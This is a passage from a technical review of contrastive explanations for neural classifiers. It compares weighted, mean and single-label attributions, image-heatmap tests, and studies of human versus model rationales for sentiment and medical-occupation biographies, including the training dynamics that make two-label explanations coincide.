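The fraction $p_s/(1-p_l)$ is label $s$'s share of the probability not assigned to the predicted label. The softmax denominators cancel, leaving $\alpha_s$, so the bracket is the weighted contrast of the gradients. Applying Gradient × Input to a probability therefore gives a contrastive explanation with every other label as a foil, and it takes only one backward pass.

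Wang and Wang point out that classifiers built with PyTorch, a common programming library, usually leave out the softmax step. Methods designed to explain probabilities, such as Integrated Gradients, therefore often end up explaining logits. Two people who run the same method on the same classifier may be explaining different quantities, one the logit and the other the probability.

The factor $p_l(1-p_l)$ makes scores from different texts hard to compare, because it is at most 0.25 and shrinks towards zero as $p_l$ approaches 0 or 1. For the nurse it is 0.084, so "nursing" scores 0.18. At a probability of 0.999 the factor would be 0.001. It is the same for every word in a text, so it does not affect their ranking.

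The gradient also underestimates large changes. Deleting "nursing" lowers the probability of "nurse" from 0.91 to 0.53. This drop of 0.38 is about twice the score of 0.18.

Both problems ease if we explain the log odds of the predicted label against all the others together:

$$\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l} = y_l - \log\sum_{s\neq l}e^{y_s}$$

The gradient of these log odds is the bracketed term without the shrinking factor. Deleting "nursing" lowers the log odds by 2.16, which matches its weighted score. But deleting "hospital" lowers them by 0.42, more than its score of 0.26, because "psychologist" becomes nearly as likely as "physician" once the word is gone, which changes the weights.

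Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found the same shrinkage when tracing a language model's answer to the training documents it was learned from. Methods for this task usually use the gradient of the log probability, which equals $1-p$ times the gradient of the log odds, where $p$ is the token's probability. This gradient nearly vanishes for tokens that the model predicts with confidence, even when those tokens state the relevant fact. In one example, a document from which the model learned the fact ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with the log-probability gradient and first with the log-odds gradient.

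Many methods avoid the problem by explaining logits instead of probabilities. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes a language model's output to its internal components, takes this approach and leaves probabilities to future work. The weighted contrast offers such methods a way to explain probabilities, since it needs only logits and their gradients.

### Tests on image classifiers

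Most tests of these combined contrasts use images. Wang and Wang tested theirs with nine networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They changed each pixel very slightly in the direction of an explanation's gradient and measured the effect on the target class. The weighted gradient raised the target class's probability and the classifier's accuracy more than the single-logit, mean or maximum gradients did. This result is almost guaranteed, because the weighted gradient points in the direction that raises the probability fastest.

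Their blurring test is more informative. It used heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that scores regions from the activations and gradients of a late layer, and from a similar method. The pictures came from five datasets of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. Wang and Wang selected pictures whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They then kept only the regions with positive scores for a class, or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. For each of the top two classes, they measured its share of the probability that the two had between them. These are the Grad-CAM results for birds:

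| Species explained | Heatmap | Share before | Positive regions kept | Negative regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | single-class | 0.710 | 0.752 | 0.440 |
| Most probable | weighted | 0.710 | 0.845 | 0.248 |
| Second most probable | single-class | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.418 |
| Second most probable | weighted | 0.290 | 0.776 | 0.137 |

For the second species, the regions that the single-class heatmap marks as evidence against the species raise its share slightly more than the regions marked as evidence for it. The weighted heatmap separates the two correctly. On the other four datasets, keeping the positive regions for the second class raised its share to between 0.75 and 0.89 with weighted heatmaps, but only to between 0.54 and 0.70 with single-class ones. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the weighted method, because the outcome depends only on the logit difference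 between the top two classes, which a single-class heatmap is not designed to explain.

In one misclassified picture of a black-footed albatross, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.22 and the northern fulmar, a similar seabird, 0.73. Blurring the regions that single-class Grad-CAM scored as negative for the albatross lowered the albatross probability to 0.01. Blurring the regions that the weighted version scored as negative raised it to 0.84, which would have corrected the prediction.

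Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether heatmaps differ between classes. For each of four networks, they took up to 1,000 correctly classified images and made a heatmap of each image for the predicted class and another for the runner-up. They measured how much the two heatmaps' top 5% of pixels overlapped, and a method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. Of the 20 pairings of five standard methods with ImageNet networks, 10 failed. Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and it failed there too when they computed the heatmaps from the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolutional layer.

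Their own method, CASE, passed in every case. It picks its foils from the classifier's record of errors, taking the classes most often confused with the predicted one, typically three. It averages their gradients into a vector $\bar\gamma$ and removes from the predicted class's gradient $\gamma$ the part that points along this average:

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\gamma\cdot\bar\gamma}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

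This removes a shared direction rather than subtracting the foils' scores, so the result does not divide up a logit difference.

However, low overlap does not show that explanations are faithful, because two random sets of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5% and pass. High overlap can also be correct, because a classifier may use the same region for both classes. Williamson and colleagues deleted the pixels that each method scored highest. On two networks, deleting CASE's pixels lowered the predicted class's probability no more than deleting those chosen by the standard methods. CASE did better than two of the five standard methods on ConvNeXt and worse than two of them on VGG. Williamson and colleagues suggest that shared features can matter more to the classifier's confidence than distinctive ones.

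Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, say that using logits is a main reason image heatmaps highlight too much. Their method computes a heatmap for each of several classes, applies a softmax across the classes at every pixel, and multiplies each class's original score by its resulting share. It sets the score to zero unless that share is clearly above an equal split. The user can supply the set of classes, use the most probable ones plus the least probable, or compare only the most and least probable.

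With the same settings, applying the method directly to the scores in the nurse example gives 1.40 to "nursing", 0.75 to "hospital", 0.35 to "she" and 0 to "patients". "Hospital" keeps half of its original 1.5 because "nurse" and "physician" share it equally. The method can therefore show shared evidence that subtraction would remove, but its results still depend on arbitrary constants. If we add 3 to the score of "hospital" for every label, its share stays at one half and its final score rises to 2.25, the highest of the four words.

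Walter and colleagues report that the method improved 18 attribution methods on 7 networks, by up to a factor of two. Detailed figures for five of the methods appear in the first version of the paper, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*. In its main test, each input is a grid of four random ImageNet pictures, and a good heatmap for a class should fall in that class's quarter. Over 12,500 grids, these were the shares of positive attribution in the correct quarter, where an even spread would give 0.25:

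| Method | ResNet-50 alone | with class comparison | Vision transformer alone | with class comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The grids suit the method because the comparison used exactly the four classes in each grid, and the evidence for each class lay in a separate place. Another test started from a blurred picture and restored the highest-scoring pixels first. In this test, the gains on ResNet-50 were only 0.01 or 0.02, and most results on the vision transformer stayed level or fell. Input × Gradient, for example, fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Walter and colleagues argue that this test favours methods that mark the whole object, whereas theirs may mark only part of it, such as the handle of a mug.

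Together, these tests are good evidence that contrasting classes makes heatmaps more specific, and weaker evidence that it makes them more faithful. The results may not carry over to text, since Eberle and colleagues found that contrastive and non-contrastive explanations of text classifiers largely agreed.

### Ruling out groups of labels in steps

All of these schemes compress many comparisons into one set of scores. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead propose a short sequence of comparisons, each of which rules out a group of labels. In their medical example, the first step explains why the classifier favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, and the second explains why it chose flu over the other viral diseases. If each step removes about half the remaining labels, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so 27 occupations would need five steps instead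 of 26 separate foils.

The groups can be existing categories, such as viral and bacterial. Otherwise, an algorithm looks for the split with the strongest evidence for the group containing the predicted label and penalizes very uneven splits.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues score each step by weight of evidence, but the idea also works with logits. The log odds of group $A$ against group $B$ are

$$\log\sum_{a\in A}e^{y_a} - \log\sum_{b\in B}e^{y_b}$$

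In the nurse example, the first step could set "nurse" and "physician" against "psychologist", with log odds of 3.98, and the second could set "nurse" against "physician", with log odds of 2.5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98 and 0.92, and their product is the 0.91 that the classifier gives to "nurse". Gradient × Input gives "hospital" 1.30 in the first step and 0 in the second, while "she" rises from 0.16 to 0.50. This shows that "hospital" helped narrow the choice to two occupations and that "she" mattered more in choosing between them. The weighted contrast combines the two steps into a single score for each word, 0.26 for "hospital" and 0.44 for "she".

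Alvarez-Melis and colleagues asked ten practitioners why a classifier that sorted news articles into six categories had not predicted certain groups of those categories. Participants could answer precisely only from the stepwise explanations, and seven answered accurately. One described the steps as a "story of how the prediction was made", but some of the more experienced participants distrusted the automatic grouping. The study had no comparison group and was too small for statistical tests, so it shows that people can use such explanations but not that they understand more with them. The grouping also affects what the explanation shows. If the first step had compared "nurse" with both other occupations at once, there would have been no second step, and "hospital" would have had a single, small score.

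### The flattering foil

An explainer who is free to choose the foil can pick one that makes the classifier look good. Suppose a recruitment firm has to show that gender did not influence the label "nurse". It could correctly report that "she" makes up 5% of the logit difference when the foil is "psychologist", and leave out the equally correct figure of 20% when the foil is "physician".

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, raise this kind of worry about explanations in general. They argue that a designer facing an audit may want to defend a decision, whereas most research assumes that designers want to reveal a system's weaknesses.

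Explaining a single label's logit without a foil does not solve the problem. "She" makes up only 8% of the logit for "nurse", and that figure depends on constants that do not affect any prediction. The explainer is also still free to choose the attribution method and the reference input. A stated foil at least lets the reader see which comparison the explainer made and ask for another.

It is better to let the person who asks the question choose the foil. This follows from treating the foil as part of the question, and it takes the choice away from the party that has a decision to defend. But a rejected applicant may not know which foil would expose a problem.

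Fixing a rule in advance also limits the explainer's freedom to choose a foil. The runner-up rule would select "physician" here and reveal the 20%, but for another biography it might select a harmless foil. The weighted contrast doesn't require choosing a single foil, and it gives "she" 16% of the total, compared with 11% for the mean. But the classifier's designer still chooses the labels, and adding many labels close to "psychologist" would shift the weights towards that comparison.

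For an audit, the strongest safeguard is to publish the word scores for every label. With methods such as Gradient × Input, the auditor can then subtract any foil's scores from those of the predicted label and look for the foil that makes "she" matter most. A search over many foils will produce some high values by chance, so the auditor should check the highest ones on more biographies, for example by replacing the pronouns and rerunning the classifier.

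## Sentiment with two labels: why the explanations coincide

When a classifier has only two labels, the foil is always the label it did not predict. If it labels a film review "positive", the foil is "negative". Eberle and colleagues began their comparison with this case and found almost no difference between contrastive and non-contrastive explanations.

RoBERTa-base labelled about 93% of test sentences correctly when fine-tuned on SST2 and about 88% when fine-tuned on DynaSent. LRP then scored every word twice, once for the predicted label's logit and once for the logit difference. The comparison covered 263 sentences from SST2 and 473 from DynaSent, all with human rationales. On both datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.99.

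Eberle and colleagues also turned the scores into rationales by selecting the highest-scoring words in each sentence, keeping as many words as people had marked. On SST2, the contrastive and non-contrastive rationales agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99, and the agreement on DynaSent was also almost perfect.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which two rationales agree, by both including or both omitting them, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two rationales each include 3 words out of 10 and have 2 in common. They agree on 8 words, the 2 that both include and the 6 that neither includes. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the words, so kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. Kappa is 1 for identical rationales and 0 when agreement is at the chance level.

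When both rationales mark the same fraction $m$ of the words and share a fraction $o$ of their marked words, the formula simplifies to $(o - m)/(1 - m)$. The last column uses this to translate the published values, assuming that rationales mark 30% of the words:

| Comparison | Dataset | Kappa | Marked words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and non-contrastive LRP | SST2 | 0.99 | 99% |
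| Human marks and LRP | SST2 | 0.46 | 62% |
| Human marks and LRP | DynaSent | 0.41 | 59% |
| Human marks and eye-tracking | SST2 | 0.31 | 52% |
| Eye-tracking and LRP | SST2 | 0.26 | 48% |

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), who collected the human marks, give the 30% figure in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*. It is the average for individual annotators, whereas Eberle and colleagues kept the words that a majority had marked, so the last column is approximate.

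Earlier studies usually told annotators the correct label and asked them to justify it. Jakobsen and colleagues instead let people choose the label and then mark all the words that supported it. Six people judged each sentence, one from each combination of two age groups and three ethnic groups. All six chose the same label for only 152 of the 263 SST2 sentences and 209 of the 480 from DynaSent. On these sentences, LRP rationales from 16 models generally matched the marks of older annotators better than those of younger ones. A kappa of 0.46 therefore depends partly on who marked the words, and disagreement among annotators limits how well any explanation can match their marks.

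The eye-tracking data come from native English speakers reading the same film reviews. Agreement with these data was lower, perhaps because readers also look longer at long or unfamiliar words, whatever their sentiment.

None of these comparisons can show whether people explain sentiment contrastively. The two kinds of LRP rationale contain nearly the same words, so any set of human annotations will agree with both about equally well.

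### Why the two logits mirror each other

With two labels, the explanations more likely coincide because of how the classifier learned its weights than because of LRP itself. Eberle and colleagues suggest that LRP already takes the only alternative into account. This describes the outcome well, but LRP would not produce it, because when it explains the logit for "positive", it starts from the weights of "positive" and never uses those of "negative". Eberle and colleagues did not test whether the learned weights are the cause, but this follows from the standard training procedure.

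That procedure minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one text is $-\log p$ of the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the final-layer weights of label $i$ is

$$\nabla_{w_i} L = (p_i - t_i)\,h$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. Suppose the correct label is "positive" and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.8. The gradient is then $-0.2h$ for "positive" and $+0.2h$ for "negative". Whatever a training step adds to one weight vector, it subtracts from the other, so their sum never changes.

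Fine-tuning normally starts with a new output layer filled with small random numbers. The sum of the two weight vectors is therefore small at the start and stays small, while their difference grows. Writing $l$ for the predicted label and $f$ for the foil, we can express the logit difference as

$$y_l - y_f = 2y_l - (w_l + w_f)\cdot h$$

If the sum of the two logits is negligible, their difference is nearly twice the predicted label's logit. The same holds for the word scores of any method that is linear in the output it explains, such as LRP or erasure, as long as the sum contributes little to each word's score. Doubling every score leaves the ranking and signs of the words unchanged, and it doesn't affect kappa or correlation. The gradient norm, which has no sign, also doubles when the two gradients are exact opposites.

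The last term is likely to be small for two further reasons. The starting weights are random, so the contributions of their entries to the dot product with $h$ tend to cancel, whereas training aligns the difference $w_l - w_f$ with the texts. The gradient that reaches the encoder is also a multiple of $w_l - w_f$, so training does not directly push $h$ in the direction of the sum $w_l + w_f$.

Published logits from a similar classifier fit this account. Hugging Face's *Behind the pipeline*, a page from the software company's course on language models, runs two sentences through a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST2:

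| Sentence | Negative | Positive | Sum | Difference | Twice the predicted logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has waited for the course "my whole life" | −1.56 | 1.61 | 0.05 | 3.17 | 3.22 |
| "I hate this so much!" | 4.17 | −3.35 | 0.82 | 7.52 | 8.34 |

Doubling the predicted label's logit overstates the logit difference by 2% in the first sentence and 11% in the second. The two logits are therefore nearly, but not exactly, negatives of each other, as expected if some of the random starting weights remain after training.

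### When the sum stays constant

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that the sum of the labels' weights for each coordinate of $h$ stays constant under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. This holds for any number of labels, and the layer has no other independent conserved quantities. Ordinary gradient descent also preserves these sums, but weight decay shrinks them towards zero. With two labels, this brings the logits closer to being negatives of each other.

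For the sentiment experiments, Eberle and colleagues trained RoBERTa with AdamW, which combines weight decay with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that Adam's updates generally sum to zero only if every label has the same step size. With two labels, the gradients are always equal and opposite, so their squares are equal and Adam gives both labels the same step size. The argument therefore holds for AdamW.

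Rounding errors can also break the balance (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Grokking or Glitching?*). Once the correct label's logit exceeds all others by more than about 16, standard 32-bit arithmetic can round its gradient to zero while keeping the tiny gradients of the other labels. The sum then starts to drift. In very long training runs without weight decay, it drifted until the correct label's logit was deeply negative. A non-contrastive explanation would then divide up a large negative number, even though the prediction was correct and confident. This is unlikely to have affected the sentiment experiments, because Eberle and colleagues stopped training based on validation performance. The logit differences in the Hugging Face example are also far below 16.

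### One output or two

A two-label classifier can also have a single output $y$. The logistic function (sigmoid) converts $y$ into the probability of "positive", as it does the logit difference in a two-output classifier. Wang and Wang prove that, under gradient descent, the weights of the single output are equivalent to $w_1 - w_2$ in the two-output version. Explaining the single output is therefore always contrastive, even when no foil is mentioned.

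Wang and Wang conclude that a two-output classifier also needs a contrastive explanation, since neither logit is sufficient alone. Adding the same constant to both logits does not change the predictions, but ordinary fine-tuning keeps that constant small and leaves each logit at roughly half the logit difference. The non-contrastive explanation is therefore nearly the same as the contrastive one, which is consistent with the kappa of 0.99.

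We can illustrate this with an invented linear classifier and the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is absolutely superb." Words not listed contribute nothing.

| Word | Positive | Negative | Positive minus negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.1 | −2.0 | 4.1 |
| acting | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| absolutely | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| drags | −0.9 | 0.8 | −1.7 |
| **Logit or difference** | **1.7** | **−1.6** | **3.3** |

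Each score in the last column is roughly twice the score for "positive", and the ranking is the same. "Drags" counts against the prediction in both explanations. "Absolutely" has almost no effect because people use it in both praise and complaints. It could be strong evidence that the sentence expresses an opinion, but this classifier has no way to represent that. Training keeps the sum of the two logits small, which discourages any word from raising both by a large amount. Shared evidence is the main reason the two explanations could differ, and these logits contain almost none.

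### More than two labels

The same argument gives a weaker result for $K$ labels. The gradients still sum to zero, because the probabilities of all labels add up to 1. If the logits themselves sum to about zero, subtracting their average from the predicted label's logit changes almost nothing:

$$y_l \approx y_l - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k y_k = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(y_l - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{s\neq l} y_s\Big)$$

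The bracketed term is the mean contrast, so a non-contrastive explanation of such a classifier already contrasts the label with the average of the others. With two labels, that average is the only foil, and the factor is one half. With 27 labels, the factor is 26/27, but the average may differ greatly from the foil a reader has in mind.

This may explain why Wang and Wang's mean-contrast heatmaps of birds were almost the same as the single-class ones. If fine-tuning leaves the sum of the logits near zero, the two heatmaps must be nearly proportional.

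The objection that non-contrastive explanations contain an arbitrary constant is also somewhat weaker here, because the average of $K$ random starting vectors is typically about $\sqrt{K}$ times smaller than any one of them.

Adam weakens the argument when there are more than two labels. Marcotte and colleagues describe a simplified version of Adam in which each weight moves by a fixed step and only the sign of its gradient matters. For a single training text, the correct label's weights move one step in one direction, and the weights of each of the other $K - 1$ labels move one step in the opposite direction. The sum therefore moves by $K - 2$ steps, which is zero for two labels, one for three and 25 for 27. The real algorithm averages over many texts, so the drift is smaller than this, but it isn't guaranteed to be zero. Adding up the logits for a sample of texts is a quick first check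 for drift in a given classifier.

The argument should fail for models that answer in words, even if only two answers are possible. In these models, the output vectors for "positive" and "negative" come from the language model's original training, not from a new layer with small random weights. In experiments by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk on language models with 125 to 760 million parameters, the mean of the output vectors was 63% to 82% as long as a typical output vector. When they modified Adam to use the same step size for every token, the figure fell to between 1% and 3%.

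Fine-tuning such a model on sentiment does not remove the part the two logits share. Once the model gives almost all the probability to the two answers, the updates to their logits nearly cancel, so the sum of the logits stays close to its value at that point, which may be large. The logit for "positive" then still includes the shared part, and subtracting the logit for "negative" removes it. This is a prediction, because Eberle and colleagues did not test T5 on the sentiment datasets. They gave GPT-2 a new classification layer, so the argument that the explanations coincide should apply to that model.

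### Adding a neutral label

With a third label, a word can be evidence for two labels at once. The next table shows the same sentence in an invented classifier that can also predict "neutral". The three scores for each word sum to zero, as they would if training had kept the sum of the weights at zero.

| Word | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Positive minus negative | Positive minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
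| superb | 2.2 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| absolutely | 0.9 | 0.7 | −1.6 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| acting | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| drags | −0.6 | 1.3 | −0.7 | −1.9 | 0.1 |
| **Logit or difference** | **2.8** | **0.5** | **−3.3** | **2.3** | **6.1** |

"Absolutely" can now raise the logits for both "positive" and "negative" relative to "neutral". It ranks second in the non-contrastive explanation and in the contrastive explanation with "neutral" as the foil. When the foil is "negative", it falls to third with a score of only 0.2, because an emphatic word hardly distinguishes praise from complaint.

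The contribution of "drags" changes sign with the foil. The word is strong evidence against "positive" when the foil is "negative", but very weak evidence for "positive" when the foil is "neutral", because even a complaint expresses an opinion, which counts against "neutral".

Each word's non-contrastive score is one third of the sum of its two contrastive scores. For "absolutely", this is (0.2 + 2.5)/3 = 0.9, which does not show how much the word's importance depends on the foil.

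The measure affects how different the explanations appear. Across all nine words of the sentence, the scores for "positive" and for "positive" minus "negative" have a correlation of 0.94. But the top two words are "superb" and "absolutely" for "positive", and "superb" and "acting" for the difference, and kappa for these selections is only 0.36. In the two-label classifier, both explanations select "superb" and "acting".

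### Did the DynaSent classifier have two outputs or three?

The two-label argument applies to SST2, but it is uncertain whether it applies to DynaSent. Eberle and colleagues call both tasks binary, yet they list "neutral" as a third label for DynaSent and do not state how many outputs the classifier had. Jakobsen and colleagues left neutral sentences out of the annotation because they considered it unclear what people should mark in them. The number of outputs can't be determined from the remaining 473 sentences, since a classifier with three outputs can still process them.

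The later paper's DynaSent models may have had three outputs. Jakobsen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the later paper, trained their DynaSent models, including RoBERTa-base, to choose among all three labels. Their SST2 models had two outputs.

The correlation above 0.99 suggests the opposite, though not decisively. In a classifier whose three logits sum to zero, a word's score for "positive" minus "negative" equals its "neutral" score plus twice its "positive" score. If the "neutral" scores were unrelated to the "positive" ones, the correlation could exceed 0.99 only if the "neutral" scores varied less than 30% as much. They could vary more if they rose and fell with the "positive" scores. Correlations this high can occur with more than two labels, since RoBERTa-base also reached 0.99 on a task with eight classes of animals.

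A model with two outputs is therefore the simpler explanation of the DynaSent result, but confirming it would require checking how many outputs the trained model had. If it had three, the two-label argument would not apply, and the near-perfect agreement would reflect how this classifier treated clearly positive and negative sentences.

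## Medical occupations: comparing model and human explanations

When a classifier chooses among five medical occupations, the labels can share more evidence than sentiment labels do, because a word such as "patients" supports several occupations at once. Eberle and colleagues therefore made occupations their main test. They compared contrastive and non-contrastive explanations from nine models with the words that people marked as reasons for the same labels. They wanted to check Miller's claim that people always explain an event relative to one that did not occur, even if they never mention the alternative. If he is right, human rationales should resemble contrastive explanations more than non-contrastive ones.

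### Two questions about the same biography

The data are 10,000 BIOS biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Eberle and colleagues used 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and collected human rationales for 100. Crowdworkers saw each of these 100 biographies with its correct label and a question. In the non-contrastive setting, the question was why the biography described the person as, for example, a nurse. In the contrastive setting, it also included a foil, such as "rather than a physician". Three people annotated each biography in each setting, and the rationale consisted of the words that a majority marked.

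The instructions differed in other ways too. Both versions listed all five occupations and asked people to mark every word that answered the question. The plain version also told them to leave out generic words. The contrastive version told them to imagine convincing someone that the person was, for example, a surgeon rather than a dentist, and to leave out words that pointed to the foil. Eberle and colleagues also gave the contrastive annotators a trial of five easy examples and excluded any annotator in this group whose agreement with the others had a kappa below 0.5.

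The models were RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, each in three sizes, ranging from 30 to 750 million parameters. Each of the nine models labelled between 87% and 90% of the test biographies correctly. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had a new classification layer, while T5 generated the label as a word. Eberle and colleagues explained the predictions with LRP, Gradient × Input and the gradient norm.

As in the sentiment tasks, each model rationale consisted of the $k$ highest-scoring words in the model explanation, where $k$ was the number of words in the human rationale.

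### What people marked

People marked an average of 4 words per biography when given a foil and 8 without one. One biography describes a surgeon trained in facial plastic surgery and in head and neck surgery, also known as otolaryngology. The rationale without a foil included "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology", but the contrastive rationale left both out. A medical degree is evidence for both surgeon and physician, so it should drop out when the foil is "physician". It is less clear why the annotators left out "Otolaryngology", since the biography presents it as a kind of surgery. Perhaps they did not know the term, or thought that physicians could practise it too.

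Eberle and colleagues also report that the contrastive rationales had lower entropy, 1.14 against 1.72, a statistically significant difference. Entropy measures how widely something is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of the total that falls on word $i$. If $n$ words have equal shares, the entropy is $\log n$. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.14 corresponds to about 3 equally weighted words and 1.72 to between 5 and 6. The entropy result therefore mostly repeats the finding that people marked fewer words, and is not separate evidence that they chose more specific ones.

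Eberle and colleagues computed Cohen's kappa between the two settings for each occupation to see whether people marked different words. Kappa ranged from 0.4 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists. Annotators within each setting agreed to a similar degree, and Eberle and colleagues conclude that the choice of words does not necessarily depend on the foil.

These values are higher than they look, because two rationales of different lengths cannot agree perfectly. Suppose a biography has 60 words, and people mark 8 without a foil and 4 with one:

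| Contrastive words also marked without a foil | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.63 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.45 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.27 |

At these lengths, a kappa of 0.4 means roughly three of the four contrastive words also appear in the longer rationale. The kappa of 0.73 for dentists is higher than rationales of 4 and 8 words can reach, so the two rationales for dentists must have been closer in length. In most cases, then, adding a foil removed words from the rationale and seldom added new ones.

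The comparison with agreement within each setting is harder to interpret because Eberle and colleagues averaged agreement within settings over pairs of individual annotators, but do not say whether they did the same across settings. If they compared majority votes across settings, the voting would have removed some individual disagreement and made agreement across settings look higher.

Cue words explain the differences between occupations. Every annotated dentist's biography contained "dental" and every surgeon's contained "surgery", and people always marked these words. The Hugging Face page *medical bios*, where the annotations can be downloaded, shows a one-sentence biography of a dentist with "nurse" as the foil. People marked only "Dental Clinic" in both settings. "Nursing" appeared in only 59% of the nurses' biographies, but people marked it whenever it did. For physicians, the best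 cues were "medical" and "medicine", which appeared in half of the biographies. People marked them in 60% to 70% of those.

The models also found physicians hardest. RoBERTa-large had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.98 for dentists and 0.80 for physicians. (The preprint calls it the best-performing model, but T5-base was slightly more accurate overall, at 89.7% against 89.2%.)

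The sample is too small to show how the choice of foil affects human rationales. Five occupations give 20 combinations of label and foil, and each biography has only one foil, so each combination has five biographies on average. Explaining why someone is a surgeon "rather than a physician" should require a more selective rationale than explaining why they are a surgeon "rather than a psychologist", but the published results combine all the foils for an occupation.

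### Do people agree more with contrastive explanations?

Human rationales agreed about equally well with the models' contrastive and non-contrastive explanations. Eberle and colleagues tested this with LRP on the base version of each model. In most cases, kappa differed by at most 0.06 between the two kinds of explanation, whether people had answered the plain or the contrastive question. For physicians, the non-contrastive explanations agreed slightly better with the human rationales, contrary to what Miller's claim would predict.

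People's marks agreed equally well with both model explanations. This was inevitable if the two explanations selected nearly all the same words, as they did for sentiment. The equal agreement shows that people's marks favoured neither explanation only if the overlap was smaller, and Eberle and colleagues do not report the overlap for occupations.

People mark fewer words when they have a foil, and a contrastive model explanation might likewise concentrate its scores on fewer words. The comparison would not show this because $k$ is set from the human rationale, so the same number of words is always selected from both model explanations. Eberle and colleagues compared the entropy of the scores separately and found little difference between contrastive and non-contrastive explanations, except for T5.

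It is also unclear whether the models' foils matched those given to the annotators. In the published example of a model explanation, the foil is the label the model ranked second. If Eberle and colleagues always used the second-ranked label, a model's explanation might have contrasted "surgeon" with "dentist" while the annotators contrasted "surgeon" with "physician".

Some differences between models and people appeared with and without a foil. Both relied mainly on nouns and adjectives, but models also gave weight to verbs, which people barely marked. Models also gave high scores to gendered words, while the human rationales contained none. Eberle and colleagues counted such words among each explanation's five highest-scoring tokens and found most of them for nurses and surgeons, the two occupations with the largest gender imbalance. (The preprint gives the imbalance as 85% male surgeons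 and 91% female surgeons. The second figure must refer to nurses, since only 9% of the nurses in BIOS are men.)

The count of top words fits the experiments in which Jacovi and colleagues removed gender information, but it is weaker evidence. A high gradient norm does not show whether "she" counted for or against "nurse". The absence of gendered words from human rationales does not show that people ignore gender, because the instructions were to choose words related to the occupation.

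GPT-2's explanations had the most gendered words, especially with LRP. Eberle and colleagues suggest this as one reason why they agreed less with human explanations than the other models' explanations did.

### How similar the two model explanations are

Eberle and colleagues also compared the model's two explanations directly, using all 1,000 test biographies and 1,000 Wikipedia summaries about animal species. The models sorted the summaries into eight classes: amphibians, arachnids, birds, crustaceans, fish, insects, molluscs and reptiles. Nobody marked rationales for the animal texts. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how the two explanations rank the words by score. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical.

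| Model | Size | Occupations | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | small | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| RoBERTa | base | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa | large | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | small | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 | base | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | large | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| T5 | small | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| T5 | base | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| T5 | large | 0.62 | 0.54 |

RoBERTa's contrastive and non-contrastive explanations are almost as similar as in the sentiment tasks, while T5's differ considerably. The largest version of each model usually has the highest correlation, but this is not true of T5 on animals.

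Even a very high rank correlation can hide a change that matters to readers. For $n$ words whose ranks differ by $d_i$, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If the five highest-ranked words in a 60-word biography changed places with the next five, each of the ten would move by five ranks. The squared differences would sum to 250, and the rank correlation would still be 0.993, but someone who read only the top five words would see two explanations with no words in common. Most words in a biography have scores near zero, and reordering only those words can lower the correlation a lot while the top words stay the same. This may be why T5-base's two explanations agreed about equally well with people despite a correlation of only 0.48 with each other.

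In one RoBERTa-large example, the highest-scoring word in a nurse's biography changed from "worked", which could appear in anyone's biography, in the non-contrastive explanation to "abortion" in the contrastive one. The preprint's text gives the foil as "surgeon", but the figure shows "psychologist", as does Eberle and colleagues' conference poster. "Psychologist" also makes more sense, since a word for a medical procedure separates a nurse from a psychologist better than from a surgeon. Eberle and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often such changes occur.

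### Model certainty

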